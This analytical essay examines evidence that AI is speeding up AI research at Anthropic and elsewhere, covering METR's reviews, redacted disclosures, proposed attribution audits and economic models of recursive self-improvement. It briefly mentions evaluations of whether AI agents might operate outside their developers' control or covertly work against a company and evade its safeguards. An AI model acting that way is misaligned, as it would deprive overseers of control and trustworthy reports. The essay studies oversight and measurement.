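Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. The mistake barely changes the total, but nobody could have found it from the public report. METR found it only because Anthropic supplied the detail.

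METR's most important objection did not require private data. Anthropic argued in February that its model could not fully automate research, but it did not address the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up progress without full automation. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Such acceleration is one of the two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold.

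METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. With that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 was automating a field of research. Evidence from public use does not exist for a model that a company has not released.

METR also found Anthropic's summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what the company had told it privately. This check is limited because both accounts came from Anthropic. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold other evidence from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR recommended that the company report earlier indicators of acceleration,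 such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

### What tests of a finished model leave out

Other outsiders tested the models directly. In one test described in the April card, Mythos Preview found four of the five main insights in an unpublished research task, while Opus 4.6 found two. The models could not have learned the answers from their training data because the research was unpublished. But five insights from one task are a very small sample. If both models were equally good and each insight was an independent trial, Mythos Preview would lead by at least this much about one time in six.

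Before Mythos 5's release, METR tested the model on 38 hard tasks. METR judged it "roughly on-trend" but could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. A test that cannot establish this limit can show that a model is at least as good as the trend predicts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is no better.

These results concern what a finished model can do. Neither test could show whether people or earlier AI systems made the advances that went into it. Even with unlimited use of every new model, evaluators could still have no evidence about what caused a bend in the trend.

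METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. This risk is separate from recursive self-improvement, because agents could be dangerous without speeding up research, and obedient agents could still speed it up.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

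*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was METR's first detailed examination of the pace of progress and its causes. It came out of a much larger investigation than the February review did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

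METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This contradicts the impression left by Anthropic's released models, whose capabilities had risen at about the old pace since April. The difference comes from unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that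 the company's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models.

Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could defend a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule it out. That is probably right, though the size of the acceleration is still uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

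Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

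### From a faster pace to its cause

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October, but it called this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that METR thought a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

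This is partly an argument by elimination, so it depends on having considered every plausible cause. It is more convincing from a group that had seen figures on compute and headcount than from someone who had seen only the scores. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This view is consistent with Anthropic's April claim that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview, but it is weaker than that claim. AI may have become the main cause of the acceleration only later.

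The 80% applies to the increase in pace, so it does not mean that AI produced 80% of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without it, the pace would have been 1.2, and the progress multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The result changes with METR's estimate of the pace:

| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Pace without AI's part in the increase | Progress multiplier |
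|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes that AI did not contribute to the earlier trend. If AI was already helping with research before October 2025, or if research has since become harder, the true multiplier is higher.

Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees put their productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April card, a twelvefold uplift would give a progress multiplier of 1.6, while Greenblatt's formula gives 2.9. The 1.6 is close to the 1.7 in the table, but this means little because employees answered the polls with little effort and METR considered them very weak evidence.

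METR's figures do not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks it had. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares METR's estimate with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the central estimate is right at double that pace. Anthropic's policy also requires a doubling compared with the pace expected without AI, and the central figures imply only 1.7 times that pace.

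But an expected doubling also counts, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that finding. Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but other readings are possible. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that, based on its expectations, it had met the threshold.

### The public and private versions of one claim

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

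Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

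The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not know how close that estimate was to the threshold, because a multiplier of 1.2 would have justified the same statement. The Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have reached that judgment by checking the public report's reasoning.

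METR's readers have a similar problem, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, METR says, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group with the same data might therefore have reached a different figure.

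Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers accelerate too. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His concern is legitimate, but it applies more to explaining the speed-up than to reporting its size. Anthropic could let METR publish its estimate of how much each broad cause contributed to the speed-up, with a range for each, without describing any research method.

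Access grew considerably over the year, while the public's ability to check the results grew much less:

| | Reader of a system card | METR's February review | METR's autumn assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Released models | Some internal results as well | Released and unreleased models |
| Staff evidence | Summaries | Survey questions and summaries of follow-ups | Informal polls and about 15 interviews |
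| Training compute and headcount | Rarely published | Not among the evidence listed | Internal data |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic chooses what to publish | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic had begun by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents, and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. McCandlish says this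 arrangement is separate from the assessment METR published in November.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. If an important advance came from a change in architecture, METR might see that the new model had improved but be unable to examine the change or find out how much AI had contributed to it.

Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a narrow assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations led by its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. An evaluator who depends on a company for other business has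 a reason to avoid conclusions the company would dislike, even with complete access to the data.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them in detail:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
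- Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

None of these assignments covers whether AI is accelerating OpenAI's research. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators have far less access than an employee, because the projects are short, they cannot use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may interview. Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. This rule would seriously restrict a study of who or what caused an advance, because the people who did the work may know things that are not in any log.

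All these arrangements are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a document at the White House in September in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The document does not include government regulation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These laws give companies a reason to be careful, but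 someone with access to the records still has to notice an error. An honest estimate that turns out to be wrong may break neither law.

### How an attribution audit could work

An evaluator with enough access could study causes directly by tracing individual advances to their origins. The audit would start with a complete list of the changes a company had adopted in training its frontier models over, say, the past year. Reviewers would check the list against the code history for important omissions. They would then select advances at random, with more weight on those that improved the models most.

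Random selection avoids the bias of Anthropic's April follow-ups, which covered only contributions that staff had already credited to Mythos Preview. Asking staff for the best human ideas would create the opposite bias.

For each advance, the code history would show when work began and who or what wrote each part. Experiment logs would show how many ideas the team tested, which ones failed, and how much computing power they used. Records of AI sessions could show whether a person or a model first suggested the decisive change. Reviewers would interview the researchers only after reconstructing this timeline, so they could ask about specific gaps and contradictions. Two reviewers could rate each case separately and publish how often they disagreed.

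They would also have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The following invented example shows why this matters more than who had the idea:

| Advance | Source of the idea | Time taken | Estimated time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better selection of training data | A researcher | 2 months | 3 months |
| Faster training code | An engineer | 1 month | 4 months |
| New training method | A researcher | 5 months | 6 months |

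People had all three ideas, so auditors who interviewed them about the origin of each advance would credit the whole gain to human research. But the work took eight months instead of 13, so if the projects ran one after another, AI made them about 1.6 times as fast. The auditors could also find that a model had suggested an idea that a person would have had a week later. AI would then deserve credit for the idea but would have had little effect on the pace.

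To explain an acceleration, reviewers would need a second random sample of advances, from before it began. If AI saved about the same share of time on advances from early 2025 as on those from late 2026, its help would not explain why progress sped up in between.

The result would be approximate. If reviewers traced 20 advances from a long list and found AI essential to five, they would estimate that AI was essential to 25% of the whole list, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 47%. That would still be enough to challenge a company that credited nearly all its advances to people, or nearly all to AI. An audit could also miss AI help spread over hundreds of small tasks, and it would tend to miss projects that AI helped researchers abandon early, because those never became advances.

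Reviewers could publish the ratings and estimated time savings under code names, which would reveal little about the methods. If a company withheld the records for some advances, the reviewers should count those advances as untraced rather than replace them. Otherwise, the company could change the result by withholding the cases in which AI had contributed most. Estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI would still be judgments, so reviewers would need randomised tests to check how accurate the estimates were.

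## The Cunningham estimate: measuring the feedback itself

An audit of past advances can show how much AI has contributed to research, but not whether that contribution will reinforce itself. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this feedback directly by estimating how much one improvement in AI adds to the next. They tentatively conclude that the feedback was too weak in 2026 for progress to keep accelerating on its own, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

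### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The feedback runs in a loop. Research produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research. With human labour and compute held constant, progress accelerates if each trip around the loop returns more than it started with:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

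In symbols, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort (staff, experiments and AI agents combined) and C is capability:

(g_A ÷ g_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Here g_A and g_R are the yearly growth rates of efficiency and research effort. The elasticities are ε_RC, the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability, and ε_CA, the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficiency.

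The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by the growth rate of research effort, g_R. This ratio accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose 1% more research effort raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ%, and every 1% of progress already made lowers it by β%. The growth rate stays constant only if these effects cancel, so λ × g_R = β × g_A. The return to research, λ ÷ β, therefore equals g_A ÷ g_R, and can be estimated without measuring λ or β separately. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at frontier companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

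Cunningham and colleagues estimate ε_CA, the response of capability to efficiency, from a regression of Epoch's index on the logarithm of training compute. They assume that an algorithm twice as efficient helps as much as twice the compute. They define capability as e raised to the index score, so ε_RC is the proportional rise in research effort per index point. On that scale ε_CA is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

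The Cunningham paper has almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so it calculates how large this response would have to be and compares the result with what is known about staff productivity.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

With a return to research of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if ε_RC is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point above Opus 4.7 on Epoch's index. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

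Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. Because ideas get harder to find, tripling it again in the same time takes three times the research effort. For the loop to keep that pace, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in its survey. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%.

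These percentages compound, so the gap is larger than it looks. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point multiplies research productivity about sevenfold a year (1.15^14 ≈ 7.1), while a 9% gain multiplies it about 3.3-fold. Over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive, rather than four times.

### How the verdict moves with the inputs

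The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. They also note that labour is only part of research, citing an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), or 3% per point. Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55-fold uplift also gives about 3%, even if research depends on labour alone.

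The calculation also mixes two models. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Mythos Preview was probably about four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index, and spreading the same uplift over 20 points lowers the estimate to 7% per point.

These corrections all strengthen the conclusion that the loop is too weak, but uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve could weaken it. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues list one of tenfold. Using tenfold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, would lower the requirement to 7% per point, and the loop would meet it.

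But that combination doesn't fit the index. With a capability response of 6.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add 15 points a year, which is about the index's whole rise and leaves nothing for the growth in training compute. A safer approach is to start from the number of points that better algorithms add each year. The requirement is then the growth rate of research effort divided by that number. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the index is about 7 points a year, which again gives 15%. Their range runs from about 2.4 to 12 points, and the requirement changes a great deal across it:

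| Change to the inputs | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms add 12 points a year | 9% | 9% |
| Algorithms add 2.4 points a year | over 45% | 9% |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 10% | 9% |
| Uplift spread over 20 points | 15% | 7% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Staff uplift is 1.55 | 15% | 3% |

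The loop comes close to passing only if we take the staff survey at face value and another input is also at the favourable end of its range. That makes the verdict fairly robust for the period it covers. But it rests on an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a July 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

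The response of research effort can also be estimated without staff surveys. Cunningham and colleagues treat a better model as equivalent to running more copies of the old one. Older estimates suggest that one index point is worth 15 to 30% more copies. If a company spends its money efficiently, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI for research. At the upper value of 30%, research effort would rise by 15% per point only if about half of all research spending went to running AI. Even a 9% rise would require a share between 29% and 58%, depending on how many copies a point is worth.

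The economists found no data on this share, although OpenAI's figures for its coding agents suggest it was very small at the start of 2026. Unless the share is now very large, this method suggests 9% is too high. The method depends on estimates made with much older models, but a company could improve it greatly by publishing a single percentage.

### A weak loop can still double the pace

AI can contribute substantially even when the condition is not met. Staff and compute at frontier companies are still growing, and a loop too weak to run by itself amplifies the growth that hiring and new chips bring.

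Multiplying the three terms gives the strength of the loop. With the 9% estimate it is about 0.56. Suppose that staff and compute alone would raise the index 14 points a year. In the economists' model, those 14 points strengthen research enough to add another 0.56 × 14 points in the long run, which in turn add 0.56 of that amount, and so on. The sum of the series is 14 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 32 points a year:

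| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

A loop strength of 0.5, half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, would therefore be enough to double the pace of progress. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of self-sustaining acceleration. For the same reason, METR's November estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace does not contradict the calibration. METR's figures imply a progress multiplier of 1.7, which would correspond to a loop strength of about 0.4 if it lasted.

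The long-run figures assume that the loop's strength stays constant. They also don't show how soon the extra progress would arrive, because the calibration estimates the ratio of λ to β but not β itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out a related gap in economic models, which leave out the time it takes to go around the loop. Growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if that time rapidly shrinks towards zero. If every new model still takes months to train and test, progress might grow faster than exponentially but never explode in that sense.

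### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The loop can also weaken as progress continues. AI agents might take over the easy parts of research and leave people with the parts that need judgment. A shortage of chips for experiments or of useful training data could also weaken it.

The evidence on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back automated researchers is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether research labour can replace research compute. Tadepalli reports that the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 if all research compute counts, so a company short of chips could largely make up for it with more labour. If only the largest experiments count, the estimate is close to zero, and extra researchers are nearly useless without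 more chips. Automated researchers could therefore speed up progress a great deal or soon end up waiting for experiments, depending on how much of the work needs the largest runs.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even reducing that process's compute to zero would only double the efficiency of training, so progress would speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also happen when there is little room to improve an algorithm. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

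METR found signs of such a limit when it let agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so a better model or a different setup might have got further.

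Training compute may also be a bottleneck, since much past algorithmic progress has helped mainly in very large runs. If new algorithms need ever larger runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress. But companies may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, and AI could help with that search.

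A growth spurt and self-sustaining acceleration could look the same at first in a capability trend. A record of which kinds of algorithm AI has improved would help to tell them apart. Gains confined to code optimisation, where results are easy to check, would suggest a spurt, while gains that also extended to model design and training data would make lasting acceleration more likely. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually bend any runaway growth into an S-curve, but they write that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

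### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model separates capability from efficiency and does not use staff surveys. He argues that a single measure of research effort is misleading because it implies that enough first-year students could replace any leading scientist. In his model, AI either can or cannot do a task, and running more copies doesn't help with tasks it can't do. He therefore requires returns above 1 for capability and efficiency separately.

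Cunningham estimates the growth in capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. To convert a longer horizon into a share of research automated, he estimates how much work consists of long tasks, using 96 software and research tasks that METR had timed people doing. In his central estimate, every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans.

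For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. He gives half the weight to the cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware, and splits the rest equally among two estimates for language-model training and one for image recognition. He then divides both the capability and efficiency growth rates by the growth in research staff, adjusting the capability calculation for how easily AI can make up for scarce human work. This gives his returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

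The capability result is less secure than its size suggests. Its central estimate of how work is distributed depends on only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability return to about 1.4. If AI also couldn't substitute for scarce human work at all, the return would drop to about 0.5.

The efficiency result depends heavily on how Cunningham weights his sources. Three of the four estimates are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale, but the fourth is 0.09 because it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. With equal weights, the efficiency return would be 0.92 and the condition would fail. Without the low estimate, the return would be about 1.26.

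Tadepalli represents this uncertainty by drawing the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, but he stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

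Tadepalli's results may seem more alarming than those of Cunningham and colleagues because he asks a different question. They ask whether the loop was strong enough in 2026, while he asks whether it would become strong enough in the long run if recent rates continued. The loop could be too weak today, while AI does a modest share of research, and become strong enough later, when AI does most of it. Both models also leave out important possibilities. Tadepalli's omits compute for experiments, probably the largest potential bottleneck, and treats AI with better judgment than any human as only a gain in efficiency.

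### The data that would fix each term

Cunningham and colleagues include a list of data they would like AI companies to publish. Most items concern quantities rather than methods:

| Data requested | Term it would help to fix |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024 | Return to research, through the growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Researchers and engineers, by seniority | Return to research, through the growth of research effort |
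| Spending on experiments, by area and over time | Return to research, and whether experiments are a bottleneck |
| Spending on running AI for research | Return to research, and the response of research effort to capability |
| Total research spending, adjusted for input prices | Return to research, as a check on the separate inputs |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Response of research effort to capability |
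| Trials that measure the benefit of a more capable model | Response of research effort to capability |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency |

Spending on running AI for research is probably the most useful figure for companies to report, relative to the effort required. A finance department can calculate it, it affects two of the three terms, and no public data on it exist. For Tadepalli's efficiency condition, companies would also have to report how much the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls over time.

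Companies may not want competitors to see these numbers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting and publish totals for the whole industry. Those totals would be enough to estimate the average strength of the feedback loop across companies, but they could hide one company whose loop was much stronger than the rest, so a reviewer checking a single developer's claim would need that developer's own figures.

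Accounts are less useful for learning whether chips limit research. The economists suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, which would be expensive. They also suggest a version that uses AI agents in place of the extra staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but managers face this question whenever they plan a budget.

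### Withholding AI and repeating old projects

An experiment with a comparison group can show what researchers would have achieved without AI, which spending data can't. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session that had no such group, because all twelve researchers worked on their tasks with AI. The organisers acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of time pressure, clear roles or practised routines.

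The randomised trials closest to what is needed took place outside frontier AI developers. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Developing product ideas is very different from AI research, but the experiment shows that a large company can randomly withhold AI from staff doing real work.

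METR had difficulty repeating its 2025 trial with software developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit of AI too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and its time records were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. It thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

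An AI company could avoid some of these problems by assigning tasks to its own staff and recording finished work instead of hours. The direct loss of output would be moderate. If AI makes people 1.5 times as productive, withholding it from a tenth of the staff for a month reduces that month's output by about 3%. If AI makes them four times as productive, the loss is 7.5%.

To estimate the missing term, the company should compare an older model with a newer one, because the condition depends on the gain per index point. The further apart the models are on the index, the fewer tasks the comparison needs. Suppose completion times for similar tasks typically differ by a factor of about 2.7 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). About 85 tasks in each group would usually be enough to tell a 15% gain per point from a 9% gain if the models were eight points apart, but it would take more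 than 5,000 in each group if they were one point apart.

Even a well-run trial could mislead. Staff with AI might start so many experiments that colleagues without it had to wait for chips, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. People who have used AI every day for a year may also have become slower at working without it. But the comparison group would still use code and tools that AI had built earlier, so the trial would understate the total benefit. The company could reduce the competition for chips by randomising whole teams and giving each a fixed computing budget, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

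Chan and colleagues propose comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same AI research tasks, which would show where human judgment still adds something. They warn that skilled participants are expensive and that results depend on the participants' expertise and the choice of tasks. Well-defined tasks favour AI working alone, while long, vague projects favour mixed teams.

Another approach is to repeat past projects with models of different ages. The company would restore the code, data and computing budget from the start of a finished project, then give the same problem to models from different years, such as 2024, 2025 and 2026. Staff could keep their tools, and the company could repeat each attempt many times. Anthropic's CoBench also uses past work from Anthropic, but it doesn't measure how long a whole project takes. Small projects would be cheap to repeat, but an advance that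 needed a frontier-scale training run might cost almost as much as it did the first time.

Newer models may have an unfair advantage because their training data included the answer or something close to it. A reviewer could reduce this risk by choosing unpublished projects that the company had kept out of training. The reviewer would also have to choose which software to run the models with. Running an old model with today's software shows the effect of the model alone, while running it with the software of its time shows how much the whole system has improved. Researchers who remember the original project could not take part in a fair repeat, so most repeats would test AI working alone or with people new to the problem. Since people chose all the original projects, repeating them would not show whether AI also helps a company choose better ones.
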